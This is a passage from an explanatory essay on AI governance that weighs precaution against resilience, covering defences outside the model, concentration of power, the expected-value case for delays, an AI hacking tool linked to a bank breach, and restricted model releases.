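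They therefore want governments to prepare for many possible futures instead of acting on one prediction. They use "resilience" to mean the ability to cope with harm when it occurs, through better monitoring, stronger institutions, technical defences and more expertise in government. They argue that the main defences against misuse should lie outside the model. A model that helps write a marketing email has no way to detect whether the sender will use it for fraud, but an email filter can check where the message came from and where its links lead. Such a defence also works when the attacker uses a model that no regulator has tested.

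Narayanan and Kapoor also object that precaution can create danger. If governments allow only a few companies to have powerful AI, everyone depends on the same few systems, and one flaw can affect them all. Restrictions also make it harder for defenders and independent researchers to learn what models can do, so some capabilities may stay hidden for longer.

Supporters of precaution can reply that attackers do not wait for others to adopt AI. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to trust an AI system, while a criminal can use one on the day it appears and put up with frequent failures. According to Faisal, ARTEX, an open-source tool that searches computer systems for weaknesses by itself, has already been linked to a hack of major South Korean banks. This is a serious problem for the argument that relies on slow diffusion, but not for the case for resilience, because the banks needed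 better defences whoever was attacking them.

The two sides find it hard to agree on delays because the answer depends on probabilities that nobody can estimate reliably. If a delay causes a loss L and prevents a harm of size H with probability p, it is worthwhile on average when p × H is greater than L. If the harm would be a thousand times as large as the loss, the delay is worthwhile when p is above 0.1%, but nobody can reliably tell a probability of 0.2% from one of 0.05% for a skill that no one has yet seen. Narayanan and Kapoor think that such estimates are too weak to justify drastic policies. Supporters of precaution answer that if H includes human extinction, even a very small p is enough.

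Excessive restrictions may delay a medicine or leave old software unrepaired, and these losses are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the people who would have benefited. Too little caution may lead to an attack or an accident, and some damage is permanent. Measures with few downsides, such as incident reporting, outside audits and better defences against disease and hacking, are easier to justify whichever mistake worries people more, because the case for them depends less on the exact probability of harm.

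The two approaches can also work together. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview was a precaution that also built resilience, since it gave developers time to repair their software. Narayanan and Kapoor's concern about concentrated power still applies, because a private company chose who got early access. Developers of open models cannot make this compromise, since they cannot give defenders a head start after publishing the weights. Before those models are released, governments have to choose between limiting access and relying on defences outside the model.
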